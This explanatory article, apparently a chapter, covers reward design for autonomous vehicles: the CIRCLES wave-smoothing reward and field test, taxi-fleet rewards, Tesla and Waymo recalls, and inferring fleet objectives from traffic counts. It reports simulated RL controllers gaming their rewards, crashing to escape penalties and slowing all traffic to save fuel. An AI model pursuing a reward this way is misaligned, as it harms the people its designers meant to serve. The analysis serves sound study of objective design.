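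Traffic can stop without an accident or a bottleneck. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 22 people drove around a 230-metre ring. Small changes in one car's speed grew as they passed from driver to driver, until a wave of braking travelled backwards around the ring. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front, makes such waves worse.

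A car can absorb a wave by leaving a larger gap before the wave arrives. Suppose traffic is moving at 20 metres per second, and the car ahead slows to 10 for ten seconds. It falls 100 metres behind where it would have been. A driver following 20 metres behind has to brake too, and so does everyone further back. A driver who has already opened a gap of 120 metres can hold a steady 20 metres per second and finish 20 metres behind the car ahead, just as the close follower does. The second driver arrives no later, uses less fuel, and doesn't make anyone behind brake.

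In a later ring experiment, one car with a controller of this kind drove among about 20 human drivers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that it reduced the variance of speeds by 50–80% and fuel use by 20–40%. There is less to gain on a motorway, because the ring experiments had about seven stop-and-go waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real traffic (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*).

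### The reward for Interstate 24

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, spent three years preparing a test on Interstate 24. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a two-layer system. A central server, the Speed Planner, sends each car a target speed based on traffic further down the road. Software in the car determines how to follow that speed, while a person always steers.

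Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the full reward for one version of the car's software:

$$r = -0.06\,\bar{E} - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.6\,I - 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the average rate of fuel use across the controlled car and the 24 human-driven vehicles behind it. If the controlled car burned 10 extra millilitres to save each of the others 1 millilitre, the total would fall by 14 millilitres and the reward would rise.

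The second term penalises the car's acceleration $a$, because hard acceleration is uncomfortable and wastes fuel. In the third, $I$ is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise. At 30 metres per second behind a car at the same speed, the range is 30 to 180 metres. A car outside this range loses 0.6 points, more than three times the penalty for the hardest braking the software can choose. The last term penalises the gap in seconds, $h/v$, unless the car is almost stationary or very close to the one ahead. A gap of four seconds loses 0.02 points, as much as accelerating at 1 metre per second squared.

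Without the gap terms, the car could save fuel by stopping, much as the cars in the merge experiment raised the average speed by waiting on the ramp. Jang and colleagues list five versions of the reward and the behaviour each produced in simulation:

| Version | Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties and opened very large gaps |
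| 2 | Adds 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps outside the range | Crashes continued, and most controllers made fuel economy worse |
| 3 | Counts the fuel of all 25 vehicles | No crashes; 20% more miles per gallon overall, but the car stayed at the largest permitted gap |
| 4 | Adds a small penalty for the size of the gap | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5, used on the road | Replaces that penalty with one for departing from the target speed | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |

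The crashes in version 1 happened because the reward contained only penalties. If a car loses 1 point a second and a crash ends the drive, crashing after 5 seconds scores −5, while driving safely for 50 seconds scores −50. The extra point per step in version 2 was evidently too small to fix this.

Version 2 used an individual reward and version 3 a collective one. Some version 2 controllers saved fuel for the car itself but none for the traffic as a whole, while version 3 saved fuel for both. The collective fuel term may not explain all of the improvement, because version 3 also gave the car a longer training horizon and a record of the leading car's recent speeds. The controlled car's own fuel economy rose by 27% in version 3, more than the average for all 25 vehicles, so a reward for its own fuel economy alone would also have favored driving in much the same way, if the car had learned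 how.

### What the simulations promised

The researchers trained the controllers on a simulated single lane. The first vehicle repeated a drive recorded on Interstate 24, and the simulated human drivers behind it followed a standard model that amplifies waves at low speeds.

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their controller on six other recorded drives. When 4% of vehicles used it, fuel economy rose by 4% on a drive with free-flowing traffic and by 20% on the drive with the strongest waves. The 20% gain fell to 15% when simulated drivers could change lanes and move into the gaps. Throughput, the number of vehicles getting through per hour, fell by 5%, and the reward has no term for the resulting delay. Allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but usually reduced throughput further.

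The version for the road had less control over the car. It could only change the speed and gap settings of the built-in cruise control, and it did not receive the distance to the car ahead. This let the team use nearly 100 cars instead of a few. Jang and colleagues simulated it with 4% of vehicles controlled and two versions of the Speed Planner. Each cell shows the result with human drivers only, then with the controlled cars:

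| Traffic | Miles per gallon | Vehicles per hour | Speed, mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 → 34.6 | 525 → 602 | 11.6 → 12.7 |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 → 46.0 or 49.2 | 2,039 → 2,073 or 2,095 | 40.1 → 39.3 or 39.2 |
| Free flow | 36.9 → 36.8 | 2,136 → 2,171 or 2,168 | 71.9 → 72.1 or 72.2 |

The gain was 21% or 30% in the wave scenario, depending on the planner, but only 9% in another congested scenario. A forecast for a real morning would depend heavily on how many waves occurred that morning.

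The free-flow row looks harmless because the team combined two controllers. When used alone, the controller trained for low speeds earned its reward by slowing everyone down. It cut the average speed in free-flowing traffic from 72 mph to 52 or 47 and raised fuel economy to 49 or 52 miles per gallon. The team therefore had a second controller take over above 60 mph.

### A week on the motorway

The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022. The cars drove in loops, and 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded the traffic around them. Ameli and colleagues calculated that a single loop would add about 176 cars an hour at each set of traffic lights where the test cars turned round. At one of these, only 355 vehicles an hour normally turned left, so the team split the cars between two overlapping routes.

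On Monday, most of the cars used ordinary cruise control. On Tuesday, bad weather kept nearly all the cars off the road. More than 80 cars ran the trained controllers on Wednesday and Thursday, but the Speed Planner's server went offline for about ten minutes on the first day and responded slowly or not at all on the second. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran the controller with the server fault repaired.

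Jang and colleagues could not observe the same mornings without the controlled cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. They therefore grouped other vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the last three days. Vehicles close behind one had less variable speeds and burned less fuel per second than vehicles further back. In slower traffic on Friday, their measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

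Smoothing would produce these patterns, but other causes could contribute. Vehicles near a controlled car also drove more slowly, and a slower vehicle tends to burn less fuel per second even if it uses no less per mile. Vehicles are also closer to the nearest controlled car in dense traffic, so some of the difference may come from comparing congested stretches of road with free-flowing ones. Comparing fuel per mile among vehicles in equally dense traffic would be a better test. Better still, the team could have switched the controllers on and off at random times, so that chance decided which traffic they affected.

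The share of controlled cars in the traffic is also uncertain. Vanderbilt University's project page, *CIRCLES*, reports that they made up about 5% of the traffic stream and smoothed the waves. These cars supplied about 1% of the data points recorded over the week, but that count includes both directions and the quieter hours.

### How much smoothing could save

Ji and colleagues attribute a 12–16% cut in carbon dioxide to the road test. There is no record of the same mornings without the controlled cars, so any such figure depends on a comparison like the one by distance. Their own study avoids this problem by calculating what smoother driving could have saved on trips with known traffic waves.

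They took nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same cameras and reconstructed the paths vehicles would have followed given the measured speeds. For each path, an algorithm then found a smoother one with the same start, end and travel time. The smoother vehicle could never get ahead of the original or fall more than 0.1 mile (160 metres) behind it. An official emissions model estimated that the smoother paths would cut carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars by 9.8–14.1%, depending on the lane.

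This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The algorithm knew the whole trip in advance and smoothed every path, whereas a real controller has to anticipate waves and can keep a gap open only if other drivers don't fill it. Earlier field tests found that large gaps encourage some drivers to cut in and others to tailgate. The simulated gains above 20% came from particular drives with strong waves, so an operator shouldn't expect them on an average morning.

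Trucks had roughly twice the potential of cars to save fuel. A reward that averages fuel over the vehicles behind could account for this by using each vehicle's actual consumption, so sparing a truck from braking would count more than sparing a small car.

### Selfish cars and better use of lanes

Smoothing rewards count other people's fuel explicitly. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, tested whether traffic can improve without any such term. Each autonomous car in their simulation received

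$$R = w_1 u - w_2 I$$

where $u$ is its own speed and $I$ is 1 if it changes lane and 0 otherwise. The cars learned only when to change lane, on a three-lane ring road 1 km long. The researchers varied the density of traffic and the share of autonomous cars, which gave 12 scenarios, and compared each with the same traffic under the simulator's standard lane-changing rules.

The trained cars changed lanes less often. In a typical case, they formed platoons in the middle and left lanes, while human drivers moved towards the right. Maximum flow rose by 90 vehicles per hour per lane with 25% autonomous cars, by 130 with 50% and by 98 with 75%.

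Grouping helps because the simulation assumes that autonomous cars follow each other more closely than they follow human drivers. A human driver keeps at least 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle, and an autonomous car keeps 1.25 seconds behind a human but only 1 second behind another autonomous car. If ten human-driven and ten autonomous cars alternate in one lane, all 20 take 27.5 seconds to pass a given point. If the autonomous cars form one platoon behind a human driver, all 20 take 25.25 seconds. Grouping would save no time in this example if every car kept the same gap. Chen and colleagues chose these values because data on real autonomous cars were lacking.

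Not everyone gained in every scenario. Chen and colleagues counted a scenario as good for both groups if neither group's average speed fell by more than a set tolerance. A 1% tolerance was enough for human drivers, but all 12 scenarios passed for both groups only at 4%, or up to 1.5 mph. So in some scenarios, cars rewarded for their own speed ended up slower than cars following the standard rules. The researchers also fitted a theoretical bargaining model to the simulated speeds and estimated that human drivers received 65% of the benefit.

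The reward is also only partly selfish. Chen and colleagues included the lane-change penalty partly because lane changes disturb surrounding traffic, and they think that when the cars change lanes less often, other drivers can do so more easily. Training the cars without that penalty would show how much a purely selfish reward achieves. All the cars also shared one neural network, as if they belonged to one company, so they followed the same policy even though each was rewarded separately.

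Cars can therefore benefit collectively without a collective reward when the driving that helps one car also helps the others, as platooning does here under the assumed gaps. An operator can't count on this in general, as the selfish fleets on congested routes showed.

### Fares and driving costs

A taxi operator starts with a collective aim, the profit of the whole fleet. *Hybrid Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (2022) divides it among the vehicles in the obvious way. When the system assigns a customer to a taxi, that taxi's reward is

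$$r = \text{fare} - \text{cost of driving to the customer} - \text{cost of the ride}$$

and every other taxi receives 0 for that customer. These rewards add up to the operator's total profit, but as with travel times, pursuing them separately may not maximise the total.

Suppose two taxis are waiting at a station where customers bring in $14 of profit an hour, while a suburb with no taxi would bring in $6. Each taxi's expected profit at the station is $7 an hour. Driving to the suburb costs $1, so a taxi that moved would earn $5 in the first hour, and neither would gain by going. But if one did move, the fleet's profit for that hour would rise from $14 to $19, because the other taxi could serve all the customers at the station.

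Hoppe, Enders and colleagues (2023), in *Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand*, address this conflict by training each taxi on the fleet's profit. They subtract a counterfactual baseline to isolate each taxi's contribution, as in the difference reward. On real-world data, their method outperformed leading algorithms with individual rewards by a statistically significant margin across various settings. Their analysis also suggests that fleet-wide rewards can help taxis spread out and anticipate demand, as in the station example.

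### What total profit leaves out

A fleet that maximises its profit can still serve some people badly. Suppose driving costs $1 per kilometre and each kilometre takes two minutes. A ride in the city centre, including the drive to the customer, covers 5 km and has a fare of $12, for a profit of $7 in ten minutes. To bring a customer from an outlying district into the centre, the taxi has to drive 7.5 km empty and 7.5 km with the passenger. The fare is $23, for a profit of $8 in half an hour. Three central rides would make a profit of $21 in the same time.

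As long as central customers keep appearing, the taxi never goes to the outlying district. The reward for a customer waiting there is 0 whether they give up after five minutes or after an hour.

Adding a penalty for the fleet's total waiting time would not help, because a sum of waiting times, like a sum of profits, favours the places with the most customers. Serving three central customers before one in an outlying district adds 30 minutes to the total wait, whereas going to the outlying district first adds 90 minutes, 30 for each central customer.

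A bonus of more than $13 for each outlying ride would reverse the choice, but then the taxi would serve every outlying request first and leave people in the centre waiting. A limit on the average wait in each district is easier to control. The operator could enforce it with an adjustable multiplier for each district, like the one for hard brakes. In this example, each extra outlying ride needed to meet the limit costs the operator $13 in profit, or 3.9% of the $336 the taxi would otherwise earn from central rides in an eight-hour shift.

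The profit formula includes only the operator's share of the cost of driving empty to a customer. Suppose one empty kilometre on a busy street delays 40 other people by 5 seconds each. At the federal value of $21.80 an hour, that delay is worth $1.21, more than the $1 the operator spends on driving. If the city charged the operator $1.21 for that kilometre, the delay would reduce the fleet's profit, and therefore its reward, without any change to the formula.

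## Judging the objectives of vehicles on public roads

Researchers can read the reward functions they study, but people who share a road with a commercial autonomous car usually can't. They can see how it drives and read what the company tells its customers and, after a problem, the regulator.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person watches the road. The owner's manual, in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, offers five speed profiles:

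| Profile | Driving style |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Stays under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | Normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes again |

These descriptions rank the profiles but contain no numbers. Only Sloth's mentions the speed limit, and an owner can't tell how far above it Mad Max will go or how small a gap it will accept when changing lanes. An earlier version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page described a setting for the maximum percentage over the limit. At 10%, a car on a 50 km/h road could go up to 55 km/h, which anyone could check on the speedometer. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, the control that once set the exact offset now selects a profile, and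 more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds.

### One manoeuvre, several explanations

Watching the car doesn't fill the gap, because the same manoeuvre can come from different objectives. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus and would have to wait another 30 seconds, at 1 point a second. Passing the bus while its red lights are flashing loses $w$ points, and the software puts the probability that they are flashing at $p$. The car drives on if

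$$p\,w < 30$$

If the software is certain about the lights, driving on shows that the penalty is below 30 points. If it has misread them and puts the probability at 5%, the penalty could be almost 600. A bystander sees the car pass the bus in both cases and can conclude only that the penalty multiplied by the probability is below 30. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty unless the observer knows what the car perceived.

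A car may follow a fixed rule or copy the human driving it was trained on, rather than weigh objectives against each other. In January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, passed a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. A car trained to imitate drivers like these could learn to pass school buses even if no one had set a low penalty for it.

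Speeding is just as ambiguous. Tesla's software exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones around Brussels where a Belgian road-safety group tested it (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). The software might have missed the signs, copied local drivers or followed its settings. Testers could separate some of these explanations by driving through the same zone with each driving profile. If the car kept to 30 with Sloth and exceeded it with Hurry, it had evidently read the limit, and the speeding came from the profile.

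### Tesla's rolling stops

Companies have sometimes described such choices themselves. In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some cars roll through junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla listed the conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A car could roll through only if the driver had enabled the function, the car was approaching at less than 5.6 mph, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise, the car stopped completely.

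Drivers enabled rolling stops by choosing a driving profile that allowed them. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, two of the three profiles at the time, Average and Assertive, did so, and Chill did not.

After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function. It knew of no collisions or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been "no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

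A reward in dollars might have scored the rolling stop above a full stop. If a rolling stop saves one person two seconds, the time is worth 1.2 cents at the federal value of $21.80 an hour. At $13.7 million for a statistical life, that would justify an added risk of death of up to about 0.9 in a billion per stop. We can't tell from the lack of known crashes whether the real risk was below this. Even if all 53,822 cars had made ten rolling stops a day, they would have taken nearly six years to reach one expected death at that rate, and the feature was in use for about 15 months. The lack of known crashes is better evidence about minor collisions, which are much more common.

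The law requires a full stop even at an empty junction, so a penalty equal to the expected harm or fine would not be enough to ensure that the car stops. A designer who wants the car to obey has to make stopping a constraint or give it priority over saving time.

### Speed profiles and the driver's responsibility

When Tesla introduced its Mad Max driver assistance mode in 2025, NHTSA contacted the company for more information. The agency said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

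That assigns responsibility after a violation, but it doesn't settle whether a company should offer the setting. The driver picks a profile by name, while Tesla decides its speeds and gaps.

NHTSA had already opened a larger investigation on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million Teslas, over traffic violations with the software engaged (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, defines the suspected defect as running red lights, entering oncoming lanes, misusing turn lanes and ignoring signals at railway crossings, or failing to warn the driver properly about such manoeuvres. The definition does not include speeding, so the investigation is mainly about whether the software recognises signs and signals and responds correctly, and it could end without anyone judging the profiles.

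A robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the evidence is thin so far: three videos and four incidents, with no crashes, in a fleet the agency puts at about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. If it does, it will need to find out whether the cars failed to recognise the school zones or recognised them and drove too fast anyway. The first would call for better perception or maps, and the second for a different speed rule or reward.

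### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's December 2025 recall shows how a regulatory filing can explain behavior that looks like impatience to a bystander. From September, some of its cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software includes features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way.

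Those features had conflicting aims, but they had been in the software for some time without making the cars pass buses. The cars began doing so only after Waymo changed how they predict what other road users intend to do, because the new method more often identified the car as being in the way. A team that reviews its objective only when somebody edits it would miss this kind of fault.

A preference check might have found the fault earlier. The designers would ask whether a car that has stopped for a bus with flashing lights, but is also blocking that bus, should stay or go. It should stay, because children may be crossing. Waymo's update in effect gives waiting for the bus strict priority over keeping out of the way. Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

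The update did not end the violations. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. To a bystander this looked like the earlier incidents, but the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer. No change to the penalty for passing active school buses would have prevented it, because the car had just been told there wasn't one. A designer could still make the car ask again when its camera data contradicts the answer.

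In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the agency wants to establish what caused them. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is a good sign, but citations cover only the violations that somebody recorded and pursued, and schools were closed for part of the period.

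Another Waymo recall, from May 2026, is easier to classify. On faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was potentially too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Since the cars had detected the water, the fault lay at least partly in how they responded. The cause could still have been a fixed rule, a penalty that was too small or an underestimate of the depth.

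### Inferring a fleet's objective from traffic counts

A fleet's routing objective is harder to observe than a manoeuvre, because every car can drive perfectly while the fleet as a whole slows other people down. Jamróz and Kucharski ask what a city could learn by counting the vehicles on each route. They assume the city knows how travel times depend on traffic, how many cars the fleet has, and how the operator weighs its own passengers' time against other drivers'. The city doesn't know which vehicles belong to the fleet. The fleet could even consist of ordinary drivers who all follow the same navigation app.

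The earlier example of a bridge and a ring road shows how the calculation works. The ring road takes 20 minutes and the bridge takes 10 plus one for each vehicle on it. Of the $x$ vehicles on the bridge, $k$ belong to the fleet. Each morning the operator predicts the other drivers' choices and then minimises its own passengers' total time plus $w$ times the other drivers' total. One more fleet car on the bridge would change its own trip by $x - 10$ minutes and delay $k$ fleet cars and $x - k$ other drivers by a minute each. At the operator's best split these effects cancel:

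$$(x - 10) + k + w(x - k) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{10 - x - wx}{1 - w}$$

For a selfish fleet, $w$ is 0 and $k$ is $10 - x$. If the city counts 8 vehicles on the bridge, 2 of them belong to the fleet.

Jamróz and Kucharski proved that there is at most one answer whenever the operator, even a hostile one, gives more weight to its own passengers than to other drivers, provided that extra traffic slows the routes in the usual way. For a social fleet, which weighs everyone equally, $w$ is 1 and the formula fails. Such a fleet brings the number of vehicles on the bridge to 5, whether it supplies one of them or all of them. They consider this a minor loss, since a city has less reason to look for a fleet that helps traffic.

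Counting errors matter more as the operator becomes more considerate. If the city miscounts the bridge by one vehicle, its estimate is off by one car for a selfish fleet and by 19 at a weight of 0.9. Rounding can also leave two possible answers. If 100 vehicles split evenly over two identical roads and 19 belong to a selfish fleet, the fleet may have 9 cars on the first road and 10 on the second, or the reverse.

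### Several objectives, one count

The method starts from a known objective and finds the cars. A city that wants to find the objective has one more unknown and no more data. Suppose it counts 8 vehicles on the bridge and knows that the fleet has 6 cars, but not how the operator weighs other drivers' time. Each of these rows fits:

| Weight on other drivers' time | Fleet cars on the bridge | Other drivers on the bridge | Total |
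|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 (slightly considerate) | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 0 (selfish) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| −1 (hostile) | 5 | 3 | 8 |

In every row, the operator does as well as it can on its own objective, given where the other drivers are. The city can't tell from the total alone which row is true.

Changes in traffic would help the city tell the fleets apart. Suppose roadworks elsewhere push two more independent drivers onto the bridge, and the operator predicts this correctly. The selfish fleet takes one car off, so the total rises to 9. The hostile fleet leaves all five in place, so the total rises to 10. The slightly considerate fleet withdraws its only car, which also gives 9, so the city would need further changes to distinguish it from the selfish fleet. The city would also have to know that exactly two drivers had moved, which is much harder to establish on a real road network.

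Identifying the fleet's cars is more practical. Robotaxis are often easy to recognise, and a city could count them on the bridge with cameras. If an operator that claimed to be selfish had 5 cars there instead of the predicted 2, either the claim would be false or the model would be wrong, perhaps because the operator had mispredicted the traffic or planned more than a day ahead. Jamróz and Kucharski model a single fleet with a one-day objective and leave competing fleets to later work.

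Cities probably can't detect much this way yet because the fleets are too small a share of traffic. The 2,895 vehicles in the November inquiry are nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, so it has about 4,000 across several cities. In the simulations that found measurable effects on other drivers, fleets made up 10% to 40% of all traffic.

### What the rules cover

US federal law applies to a car's objective mainly through its rules on safety defects. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked how the system works and which measures, criteria and values the company had used to test it. A company that doesn't answer such a request risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The agency could therefore ask about a reward function if it had reason to connect the function with a defect. It can also press for a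 change without seeing the reward function. In 2023, it told Tesla about concerns in four road environments and asked for a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*. Fortune (2023) reported that the resulting recall covered 362,758 cars that could misbehave at junctions and did not always follow speed limits.

The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching average drivers. Before deciding on its school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass buses illegally. A robotaxi might compare well by that measure, since at least five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

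European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles require them to obey the traffic rules of the country they drive in. A 2024 California law lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car commits a traffic violation. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is unusual because it restricts the objective itself. If a car can't avoid endangering one person or another, its software must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age.

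None of these standards for driving would stop a fleet from making other people's journeys longer. A careful and competent driver may take any open road, so 500 robotaxis sent over the same bridge could each meet that standard. Defect investigations cover safety risks, not minor delays. A city could regulate routing with measures such as road charges or licence conditions, but it would need to know what the operator is minimising, or at least measure the effect.

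### Whether operators should disclose their objectives

The best argument for disclosure is that people outside the car bear some of the consequences. If a company decides how far its cars may exceed the speed limit in a school zone, parents there have an interest in knowing the number. The rolling-stop report shows that a company can publish such a choice without publishing its code. The conditions it lists fit on one page, and a reader can object to any of them, for instance by asking how the car can be sure nobody is behind a parked van.

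Disclosure would also make traffic counts more useful. If a city knew a fleet's size and declared objective, it could calculate where the fleet's cars should be and send someone to check. Jamróz and Kucharski mention that a navigation provider might have to reveal some details of how its system works.

Companies can reply that the weights are trade secrets. NHTSA already accepts requests for confidentiality, and a company that makes one has to supply a redacted version for the public. That protects the company, but a regulator may then understand a car's objective while the people around the car don't.

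A more serious objection is that it is hard to tell from the reward weights how a car will drive. GigaFlow's cars, for example, rarely crashed despite a small collision penalty. A planner trained to imitate people may have no reward weights to publish. Waymo's cars began passing school buses after a change to their prediction software, so a published list of aims could have stayed accurate while the driving got worse. Some disclosures could also make courteous cars easier to exploit.

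These objections apply much more strongly to publishing a complete reward function than to publishing deliberate choices and test results. Tesla could state how far each driving profile may exceed the speed limit, and Waymo could report how many times per thousand encounters its cars pass stopped school buses. Both figures would stay meaningful even if the company replaced its whole training method, and outsiders could check them on the road.

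The case for disclosing the objective itself is stronger for routing. The objective may consist of a few weights, which outsiders can't recover from ordinary traffic counts or from any single car's behaviour. An operator could report the weights and the number of cars to the city in confidence, which would let the city test the claim while keeping the information from competitors.
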